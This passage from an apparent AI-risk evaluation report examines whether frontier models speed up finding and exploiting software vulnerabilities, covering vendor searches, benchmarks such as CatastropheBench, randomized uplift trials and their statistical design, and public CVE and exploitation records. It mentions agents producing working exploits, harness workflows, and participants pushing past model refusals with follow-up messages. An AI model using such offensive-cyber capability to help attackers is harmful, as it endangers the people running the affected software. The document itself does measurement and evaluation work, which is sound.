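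Some of the human contribution is known. For Windows, whose source code is secret, Anthropic's staff supplied the program files and reverse-engineering tools. TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* reports that they told the model to reconstruct the relevant part as readable code and check its conclusions against the original. The Android search included tests on a real Pixel 9 phone. Staff also chose the targets and built the system that ran many agents in parallel.

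Outside researchers have sometimes had to steer more actively. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a search in which Claude first returned five plausible bugs that all required unusual settings or the user's explicit approval. The researcher replied that the affected users had default settings and had done nothing suspicious. Claude then listed seven supposedly exploitable flaws, and the researcher, still doubtful, asked for a demonstration. Each prompt took seconds to type, but the researcher had to know which findings were worthless.

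The skill required to find and exploit vulnerabilities seems to be falling. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one user said that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models, which had needed detailed instructions. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

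The tripwire allows for human guidance, but the hours experts spend on prompts, equipment and checking count toward the budget in the acceleration factor. A chain that took five minutes of an expert's guidance is evidence of a far larger speed-up than one that took five weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI don't report these hours in their accounts.

### Are newer models better at discovery?

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, assessing exploitation separately from discovery. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and most of them measure exploit development. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploitation was correct.

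It found much less support for a leap in discovery. The surge in vulnerabilities among Glasswing partners coincided with up to $100 million in free model use, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, whose code several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview improves discovery mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human time. That would speed up the confirming step in the earlier six-step table more than the step of forming a suspicion.

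Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, was similarly unsure. After critics called his explainer on Mythos alarmist, he responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

A comparison by Anthropic mostly supports Epoch AI's distinction, though it suggests some gain in discovery too. Anthropic regularly runs its models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels in about 250 to 275 cases and the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest levels in 595 cases, a little more than twice as many, and took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Both models had the same number of runs, but a run with a larger model may cost more.

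Epoch AI had complained that every benchmark measuring the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code was close to its maximum score. Later in the year, Anthropic built a small benchmark for finding logic errors. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), it contains 21 bugs from four open-source projects. The agents received the unpatched code with no hint about the bug, and had three runs per bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

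Some of that improvement may come from models remembering the bugs. Anthropic asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had been public since 2024 or earlier. On the nine of the 21 bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, Opus 4.5 scored one and Mythos 5.2 scored five. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that the models did get better at discovering bugs.

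The runs also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to maintainers, and the other 127 appeared to be new. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest methods worked best. In a separate search of current software, an agent doing plain code review found undisclosed flaws in macOS and in Caliptra, firmware that checks whether a chip's other software is genuine.

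The most telling evidence comes from Firefox, because several strong models searched it in turn. In November, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found high-severity flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the browser. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* adds that the model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously thought.

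If earlier models had already found every flaw that AI could find, as they seem to have done in curl, GPT-6 Cyber should have found few. The 81 flaws it found therefore suggest that it is better at finding them than earlier models were. They don't prove it, because OpenAI may have spent more than earlier searchers, and Mozilla may have written some of the flawed code after the earlier searches.

GPT-6 Cyber also contributed to other discoveries in 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) mentions a critical vulnerability in Brotli, a compression library. OpenAI's researchers used the model with others to show that the flaw could let attackers remotely run code in affected applications. In a mock power plant run by Dragos, an industrial security company, the model found two zero-day vulnerabilities in software for managing protective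 equipment. The Linux search described earlier, which produced 948 exploits, also used GPT-6 Cyber. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The other 360, or 38 percent, were already known, slightly fewer than the counts of patches and public discussions suggested.

### Results from cheaper and open models

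If older or smaller models can find the same flaws, the newest model adds less to the rate of discovery. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow for coordinating commercial models and reports that it replicated the kind of findings Anthropic had announced. It concludes that the capability lies in both the model and this harness, the software that divides the work and passes results between agents. O'Connor and Roccia similarly argue in *Mythos* that security workers could already do this with the right workflow. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

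Replication is easier than discovery, though. Once Anthropic had published the OpenBSD flaw, anyone repeating the search knew that the program had a flaw and which part of it was faulty. A model that is shown only a short piece of code also skips most of the search. And a small model that calls nearly every piece of code faulty will flag real flaws too, so testing the claim requires counting false alarms. A fair test would give the cheap model and the expensive one the same unsearched program and the same budget.

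The harness argument still matters for safeguards. If a good harness can make up for much of the difference between models, keeping the best model private will slow attackers less than the developer expects.

### CatastropheBench

CatastropheBench turns a search of current software into a pass-or-fail test. Its first targets were current releases of OpenSSH, nginx, PostgreSQL, MySQL, Firefox and two programs from Apache. ZeroPath doesn't plant flaws in them, and a given release may have no exploitable flaw. All the targets except Firefox are server software that runs on a large part of the internet, so an exploit that gave control of one of them would almost certainly be high-value.

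To get credit, an agent must make the target run a small program inside the container. The program prints a secret number and records that it ran. A crash or a convincing report isn't enough. The number changes each time the target starts, so an agent can't reuse an old one. Reading the secret file doesn't count either, because it leaves no record that the program ran.

The agent then submits one finished exploit, and the test system replays it against other versions of the same software, such as those packaged for different kinds of Linux. The exploit must work on all of them. This rules out attacks that depend on a quirk of one installation, but it also makes the test stricter than real life, where an attacker may need to break into only one version.

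ZeroPath published no scores when it released the benchmark in July 2026. Models may have succeeded even if no scores appear later, because Valentine says that ZeroPath treats any success as a live zero-day and may withhold the result until the software's maker has had a chance to fix the flaw. It would not be surprising if the strongest models could score above zero, given the Chrome and Linux attacks that Anthropic described in October, although neither Chrome nor the Linux kernel is among the first targets.

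A zero means only that particular agents failed on particular releases within a time limit. An agent with a 1 percent chance of success per run would fail all of 30 independent runs 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), so the evaluator would probably record a zero. An attacker who paid for 1,000 runs could expect about ten successes. A zero is therefore reassuring only after many runs, and the number should be close to what a well-funded attacker could afford. A single valid success would be informative even after only a few runs.

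### The missing denominator

All the searches described here measure findings with AI, which is only the numerator of the acceleration factor. None included a comparison with an equally funded team of people searching the same code without AI.

Historical figures only partly fill the gap. The 14 high-severity flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox equal almost a fifth of the number that Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mozilla must therefore have fixed a little over 70 that year, or nearly three every two weeks, so the model's two-week search found flaws at about five times that rate. But the 2025 figure covers everybody who reported flaws, with an unknown number of paid hours, and some of those people probably used AI. The model's search was also new, and it would probably have found flaws more slowly in later weeks.

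Leaving staff time out of the cost of a search can also distort the factor. Suppose, using invented figures close to those for OpenBSD, that agents find 40 flaws for $20,000. The same money would pay a skilled researcher for about 130 hours, in which she would find four comparable flaws, so the factor is ten. If staff also spent 130 hours building the harness and checking the agents' reports, the search cost $40,000. A researcher with that budget would find about eight flaws, so the factor drops to five. If instead the agents' flaws were mostly crashes and the researcher's gave full control, the value-weighted factor could be below one.

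Experts sometimes estimate from experience how long the same work would have taken without AI. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional penetration testers thought would have taken them weeks. Palo Alto's claim of a year's work in three weeks implies a speed-up of about 17 times. Both estimates come from people with relevant skill, but they are guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI. The first covers only writing exploits, while the second covers penetration testing, which includes finding weak passwords and bad settings as well as new flaws.

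Comparisons between models are more reliable, since developers can run two models on the same code. They measure progress from one model to the next, though, and the tripwire's factor is measured against people without AI. The two can be combined:

r₁/r₀ = (r₁/rₘ) × (rₘ/r₀)

Here rₘ is the rate with an older model. If a team finds three times as much with the older model as it does unaided, and twice as much with a new model as with the older one, the new model's factor is six. Anthropic's crash test gives a rough value for the ratio between the new and older models. One careful trial comparing the older model with people working without AI would give the other ratio. Every later model could then be compared with that older model instead of with a new group of unaided researchers.

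## Trials comparing researchers with and without AI

Using AI to search current software doesn't show what the same people would have found without it, but a trial comparing researchers with and without AI can measure this. Karnofsky's suggested limit eval for this tripwire calls for such a comparison, using vulnerability researchers who have early access to a strong model and guidance on using it well.

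A trial comparing researchers with and without AI measures the acceleration factor directly. A benchmark only measures how well a model handles tasks that an evaluator has prepared. Estimating a rate of discovery from a benchmark score requires guessing how closely real work resembles those tasks, how much time false alarms waste, and what researchers would have found without AI.

Such guesses can be badly wrong. Language models score well on biology benchmarks, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial of 153 novices in which having a model didn't help people finish a series of virology laboratory tasks. The series was completed by 5.2 percent of those with a model and 6.6 percent of those with just the internet.

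### A full design

Karnofsky describes the test in one sentence, so a developer would have to settle the details. The participants should be people who already find flaws in hardened targets, because the tripwire concerns work beyond the human state of the art. The developer should choose at random who gets the model. If researchers chose for themselves, those already best with such tools might join the AI group, and the developer would mistake their skill for the model's effect.

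Both groups get the same number of weeks and the same total budget. The AI group pays for its tokens out of that budget, while the control group can spend the same amount on computers for fuzzing or on extra researcher hours. The control group keeps its usual fuzzers and static analyzers, because the comparison is with good current practice.

Every group works on the same fixed versions of the same hardened targets, such as a browser and a phone's operating system, and divides its time among them in the same way. Otherwise one group could raise its count by moving to easier software.

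Judges then rate the novelty and value of each finding without knowing which group made it. Someone should first rewrite the reports in a standard form, because experts may recognize a model's prose. The judges also need the software maker's private list of known flaws to check novelty. They shouldn't rely on a model's own severity ratings. In a test of several models on real code, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found from maintainers' feedback that the models typically overstated severity. Depending on the model, 5.5 to 34.5 percent of the security reports were false.

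The organizers report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker, whichever group found it. They should publish their analysis plan before the trial and the final counts after it, so a developer can't quietly drop a trial with an awkward result.

In a third group, AI works alone on the same targets with the same budget. If it finds as many vulnerabilities as the researchers with AI do, expert skill no longer limits how fast they are found, and anyone who obtained the model could find them as quickly. A trial without this group could understate the danger, because people may slow a strong agent down.

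### How many researchers a trial needs

High-value findings are rare, so luck strongly affects how many each group finds. If findings occur independently at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. A group that would find nine flaws on average will typically find between six and twelve.

Suppose the true acceleration factor is R. The planners want an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. The control group then needs an expected count of about

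λ = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/R) / (ln R)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a factor of three, the formula gives 7.84 × 1.33 / 1.21, or about 9 findings. The table assumes that a researcher without AI makes two high-value findings a year.

| True acceleration factor | Expected findings without AI | Researcher-years in each group |
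|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

The figure of two findings a year is a guess. If each researcher instead made one finding every two years, detecting a threefold speedup would take about 17 researcher-years in each group.

A trial needn't last for years, because 26 people can do a little over four researcher-years of work in two months. Using many people for a short time also reduces the effect of differences in skill. If researchers' true rates vary with a standard deviation of half the average, detecting a threefold difference between the groups would take about eight people in each group for a full year, or about 29 in each for two months. The shorter trial would need about five researcher-years per group instead of eight. But two months may be too short to learn how a browser works.

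Weighting the findings by value further increases the number the trial needs. That number doubles if the standard deviation of the values equals their average.

These numbers are only enough to show that AI speeds up the work. If the control group made 9 findings and the AI group made 27, the 95 percent confidence interval for the speedup factor would run from about 1.4 to 6.4. A developer with a tripwire set at five wouldn't know whether the model had crossed it. Distinguishing a true factor of three from one of five would take about 40 findings in the control group, or 20 researcher-years in each group.

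### What the published trials measured

The controlled studies published so far use puzzles, small programs or planted flaws, and many of their participants are novices. None of the studies measures how fast researchers find novel, high-value vulnerabilities.

The largest trial comes from RAND, which ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 157 participants, half of whom were randomly given access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three complete attack chains covering network operations, attacks on an operating system, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Because the trial studied lower-skilled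 attackers, it included novices and people with technical skills but no expert vulnerability researchers.

AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how often participants completed these chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. A comparison between two groups of 40 people has a margin of error of around 20 points, so even the larger gain could be due to chance.

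Novices who finished a challenge worked 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped slower participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, including them would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-up messages. A limit eval should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since someone who stole the model's weights could probably remove the refusals.

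Among studies with expert participants, the closest to vulnerability research is about reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 experts and 24 novices two small programs each, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. Two researchers graded the participants' explanations against a list of points, and the team divided each score by the time taken.

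AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98 percent (p = 0.03), which brought them level with the experts. The experts' own rate didn't change significantly, and AI sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. But the study could easily have missed a moderate gain among experts, because with 24 expert sessions with AI and 24 without, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the change was at least 0.8 standard deviations. The participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and could read the code but not run it.

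*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's test of its Llama 3 405B model with 62 volunteers attempting hacking challenges. The volunteers worked for an hour without the model and then an hour with it. The researchers found no significant rise in success rates, but warned that they could detect only large effects. Because the hour with AI always came second, practice or tiredness could also have affected the result.

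### How AI does alone

Later work on the same tasks supplies a rough version of the third group. RAND's team gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People given eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. The operators put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

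These agents used 2026 models, while the human participants had 2025 chatbots, so the comparison doesn't show how much people slowed the AI down. But it does show that the trial's weak results are little reassurance about current systems. One model also built on another's progress in the same target, so a trial should reset every target between attempts.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, working alone, on Basque and colleagues' two programs and compared each model with the ten people who had understood each program fastest. Three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored well enough on both programs to rule out being more than one point out of seven below the people. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 and 47 minutes, so the models were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast.

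Those ratios aren't acceleration factors for the tripwire. Some of the ten fastest people probably had help from AI too, since everyone had it for one program. The programs also have under 500 lines of source code each, and the strong models worked by reading code from all over the program and rarely going back. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, Doria and colleagues found that the decompiled code was too long for a model to hold at once in 1.9 to 39.1 percent of cases, depending on the type of program.

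*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players, most of them undergraduates, who had an AI assistant in a live hacking contest at a university. It also tested autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, for $96.32 in model costs. Poor prompts and missing context often limited the human players more than the model's reasoning did. The contest had no randomized group without AI, so it can't give an acceleration factor, but it supports Karnofsky's point about guidance. A trial will understate a model's ability if researchers have to learn to use the model during the trial.

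### Substitutes for a trial

A cheaper method is to compare a researcher's output before and after adopting AI. The person stays the same, but their targets, working hours and experience can change. The method also relies on very small counts. Suppose a researcher made two findings last year and six this year with AI. Even if her true rate hadn't changed, there would be a 14 percent chance that six or more of the eight findings fell in the second year. Researchers whose output rises suddenly are also more likely to publish their figures, which can make AI's effect look larger than it is. The comparison can also understate the effect, because rivals with AI may have already found the easier flaws.

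Bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have records covering far more people. But those records don't show how many hours people worked, and they usually don't show who used AI. A rise in reports may simply mean that more people joined or that rewards went up. The records also omit the people with the most valuable findings, who sell their exploits to brokers or keep them for attacks.

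HackerOne, which sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in the result, compared AI agents with human testers. The agents cost $18 to $60 an hour and were good at finding default passwords, bad settings and outdated services. These weaknesses matter to customers, but none is a novel vulnerability, so an advantage in finding them is weak evidence about whether AI has crossed the tripwire.

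More striking evidence comes from Anthropic, where engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and had one the next morning. There was no control group, but hardly anyone in their position could have done this overnight without AI. The account does suffer from selection bias, because Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried and got nothing, and the engineers worked at the company that built the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls the published successes a "highlight reel" and points out that the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output is unknown. The anecdote is good evidence that AI lowers the skill needed to get an exploit, but it doesn't show how much faster an expert would work with AI.

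### Slow trials and scarce control groups

A trial's results can be out of date before they are published. Participants in RAND's trial finished in January 2026, and agents could solve all the challenges by April, but the results didn't come out until the end of May. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long for results on each one.

However, the largest effects are the quickest to detect. A trial with one researcher-year in each group would probably detect a tenfold acceleration, and twelve people per group could complete it in a month. If the trial found no clear difference, a tenfold acceleration would be unlikely, though a twofold or threefold one would still be possible. The developer could then compare later models with the tested one, as described earlier, without a new control group.

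If a researcher-year costs $300,000, the two human groups in a trial designed to detect a threefold effect would cost about $2.6 million, roughly twice the model costs of OpenAI's search of Linux. Finding the researchers may be harder than paying them. Basque and colleagues say that expert reverse engineers are difficult to find and schedule, and their study needed only a few hours from each participant.

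Researchers who use AI every day may also refuse to work for months without it. In a survey from 2024 and 2025 by Basque and colleagues, 32 percent of 153 reverse engineers said they used language models often or always for reverse engineering. Basque and colleagues sought out people who had used such models, so the share in the whole profession was probably lower, but it has surely grown since. Researchers who do agree to join a control group may be unusually sceptical of AI or out of touch with current methods, and others in the group may use AI secretly.

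Researchers are more likely to agree to a crossover trial, like the one Basque and colleagues ran, because everyone works with AI for half of it. The design also compares each researcher with herself, which removes much of the variation in skill. But researchers who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than they did before it existed, and the trial would then overstate how much AI speeds up the work. A developer that wants a sound measurement of the unaided rate should therefore take it soon, while some skilled researchers still regularly work without AI.

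## Records of disclosed vulnerabilities and real attacks

Public records cover every disclosed vulnerability and every attack that somebody noticed and reported, while a trial covers a few dozen people for a few months. If AI is dramatically speeding up discovery and exploitation, the effect should eventually appear in these records. But they have no control group, so a change in the counts may have little to do with AI.

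Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looks for such a change between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 CVEs in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Exploited zero-days, which attackers used before a patch was public, rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

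| Google's measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disclosures in one month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 2.1 |
| High-risk disclosures in one month | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) | 2.7 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January–August 2026) | 1.7 |
| Exploited high-risk vulnerabilities per month | 2.3 (2025) | 9.4 (January–August 2026) | 4.0 |
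| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (January–August 2026) | 1.4 |

Google saw attackers exploit 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Nearly all of the growth in disclosures therefore comes from flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

The fourfold rise in exploited high-risk flaws looks like the figure most relevant to the tripwire. But Google rates the risk itself, and if its analysts raise a flaw's rating after learning of attacks, the measure is partly circular. It also combines zero-days with n-days.

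### Why Google credits n-days

Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days, and its figures support this by a small margin. If the totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, accounting for four of the seven additional exploited flaws each month. Zero-days account for the other three.

Google offers AI as a possible reason. In a passage quoted in Greig's *Google* (2026), it writes that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have language models compare software versions, patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* gives Google's reasoning that someone hunting a zero-day has to search a whole program, while someone hunting an n-day can start from the old code, the new code and the maker's notes on what changed. The laboratory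 results on known Linux flaws make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that the attackers in Google's records used AI.

Zero-day exploitation also rose unevenly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August. The eight-month average was 11 a month, or 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged a little over nine, about one a month more than in 2025.

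Earlier years varied by more than that. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and they say the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. A full year at 11 a month would total 132, well above the record, but that projection depends heavily on whether August was the start of a lasting increase or a single bad month. A few campaigns that each used several flaws could produce such a month.

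### Why the ratios aren't acceleration factors

The acceleration factor compares the same people, on the same budget, with and without AI. Google's ratios differ from it because they compare the whole world at two dates, and the number of people searching, their budgets and their targets all changed in between.

Suppose the people who adopt AI had been making a share u of all findings, and AI multiplies their rate by k. If everyone else carries on as before, the total grows by a factor of

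1 + u(k − 1)

Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.1, but the total alone doesn't show whether anyone began finding vulnerabilities faster, or by how much. The same growth would result if people who had been making a tenth of the findings became twelve times as fast, if people who had been making half of them became 3.2 times as fast, or if 2.1 times as many people were searching at the same speed as before.

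January 2026 is also a poor baseline because some researchers were already using AI to search for vulnerabilities, so comparing August with January leaves out whatever AI had contributed by then.

Exploitation counts are an even less direct measure of the factor, because they depend on what attackers want. A criminal group that extorts companies needs people to choose victims, negotiate and launder the money. If AI gave it ten working exploits instead of two, it might still attack about as many companies. A spy agency might keep the extra exploits in reserve. An AI system could therefore cross the tripwire without much immediate change in attacks. The counts can also rise without attackers finding anything new, if they learn to reuse old exploits more efficiently.

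### Flaws that AI probably found

Google also compared flaws it identified as probably found by AI with the rest. Half of the AI group and 26 percent of the others allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine over a network. Google rated 58 percent of the AI group as medium risk and 39 percent as low risk, compared with 28 percent and 69 percent of the others.

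These percentages leave about 3 percent of each group rated above medium, the range that matters most for the tripwire. So AI's findings were less often trivial, but no more likely to fall in that range.

The authors think the difference arises largely because research programs tend to point AI agents at infrastructure and at code that guards sensitive privileges. Choice of target alone could produce a gap of this size, even if both groups were equally skilled. Suppose that 60 percent of flaws in network equipment allow remote code execution, and 20 percent of flaws in other software do. If three-quarters of AI's findings are in network equipment, 50 percent of its findings will allow remote code execution. If 15 percent of everyone else's findings are in network equipment, 26 percent of those findings will.

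The comparison also depends on knowing which flaws AI found. Help Net Security explains that CVE records have no standard field for this. Some AI findings must therefore be in the "other" group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But selective labeling may have the opposite effect, because a company that sells an AI security tool is more likely to advertise a remote takeover than a minor bug. The records also undercount AI findings because cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

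A separate count suggests that attackers don't particularly favor flaws found with AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent, which VulnCheck says roughly matches its rate for all vulnerabilities. Many of the 1,061 are recent, so attackers may exploit more of them later. The 1.3 percent isn't comparable to Google's 0.23 percent because the two organizations count exploitation differently.

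### Attacks that come before the patch

People often cite the mean time to exploit published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, as evidence that attackers are getting faster. It is the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Mandiant's yearly report, M-Trends 2026, puts it at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

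The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks begin after the patch. Suppose analysts record five flaws, two first exploited 60 and 10 days before their patches and three first exploited 5, 10 and 20 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five. The mean is so much lower because it includes a zero-day exploited 60 days before its patch.

The figure can even appear to improve when attackers are doing more harm and getting to new patches sooner. If attackers in this example also exploited five more n-days, each only two days after its patch, the mean would rise from −7 to −2.5. Software makers could also bring the mean closer to zero by patching zero-days sooner, with no change in what attackers can do.

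Mandiant's figure of minus seven days is for 2025, before the models that produced the most striking laboratory results. According to Hindustan Times, the same M-Trends report, published on March 23, does not describe 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The figure is therefore a baseline for judging later years and weak evidence that AI had already sped up attacks.

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether attacks are getting faster. The median time between a CVE's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share of listed flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93 to 23.43 percent. That share should have risen if AI had been giving attackers many more zero-days, unless exploitation of already published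 flaws grew even faster. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a number VulnCheck describes as steady, even though the number of new CVEs kept rising.

VulnCheck's median of plus 80 days and Google's mean of minus seven days are compatible. VulnCheck counts the days from the CVE's publication to the flaw's addition to the list, which may be well after the first attack. Its figures also end in June, so they leave out the exceptional August in Google's data.

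### Who used the zero-days of 2025

If AI were lowering the skill needed to find a zero-day, we would expect groups that used to have few to have more. Charrier and colleagues provide a baseline. They linked nine of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to criminals who were probably or certainly after money, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. They linked at least ten to Chinese espionage groups, compared with five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. The number linked to North Korean groups fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025.

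Such small counts can double or fall to zero for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise from nine criminal zero-days to 15 would be hard to interpret, unlike a rise to 50. Money also affects the counts, because a government that buys an exploit needs neither AI nor its own researchers. For the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups.

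### What else could move the counts

More people may simply be reporting flaws. AI companies gave security teams free use of their models in 2026, and open-source maintainers received reports from many newcomers. The count depends less on the newcomers' skill than on the hours they put in. Some of this is an effect of AI, because people who couldn't find flaws before now can. The acceleration factor excludes this effect because it holds the number of people searching fixed.

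Cataloguing also affects the totals. A company that finds ten similar mistakes in one component may request one CVE or ten. Timing affects them too, because large software makers publish many flaws on the same day. ITPro reports that Google attributed the rise in high-risk disclosures to a growing number of affected vendors and to concentrated disclosure cycles. Averages over several months would therefore be safer than comparing one January with one August.

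New software explains little of the rise in disclosures. Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026. The exploitation rate Google reported implies roughly 61,000 total disclosures between January and August, so AI-related software accounted for about 2.5 percent.

Better detection can raise the recorded number of exploited vulnerabilities even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Charrier and colleagues think researchers recovered more complete exploit chains from attacks on phones in 2025 than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one link. Each extra link added a zero-day to the count. AI may also affect how visible an attack is. Google says the AI hacking tools it saw in use during 2026 "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and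 launching exploits* (2026). Investigators would then notice a larger share of AI-driven attacks than of careful human ones.

Other attacks take months to discover. In late September 2025, Google began tracking a campaign in which criminals emailed executives claiming to have stolen data from Oracle business software. The attackers had been exploiting the software since at least August 9, weeks before a patch existed, and suspicious activity went back to July 10. Without the extortion emails, Google might have learned of the flaw much later. Spies don't send such emails, and Charrier and colleagues believe their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low because those devices are hard to monitor. Later discoveries will add more to the 2026 figures than to the 2025 ones, so the true rise in exploited zero-days may be larger than 1.4 times.

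Attackers were also getting faster for reasons that don't depend on AI. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese espionage groups as increasingly good at sharing exploits, which lets several groups attack the same n-day soon after its disclosure. Exploitation was already growing before 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores and confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That is a larger proportional increase than the one Google found in the total for 2026.

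The trackers disagree about how many flaws were attacked as well as about the trend. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck found attacks on 422 of the flaws published in 2025, more than three times Google's 127. Each organization has its own sources and standard of proof, so a trend within one organization's records is more reliable than a comparison between two organizations, provided that the first organization's methods stayed the same.

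The number of published exploits would be an even worse measure than the number of attacks. PHP, a programming language used by many websites, received patches for two flaws on October 21, 2026, and hundreds of purported exploits for them then appeared online. Help Net Security says that none of them worked and that they added to the many fake exploits written by AI models. Security workers still had to check each one.

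### Two readings of the flat zero-day count

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the modest rise in exploited zero-days. Either AI is good at handling known flaws but can't yet find important new ones on a large scale, or attackers are using AI to find them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely, given how many defenders are also searching with AI.

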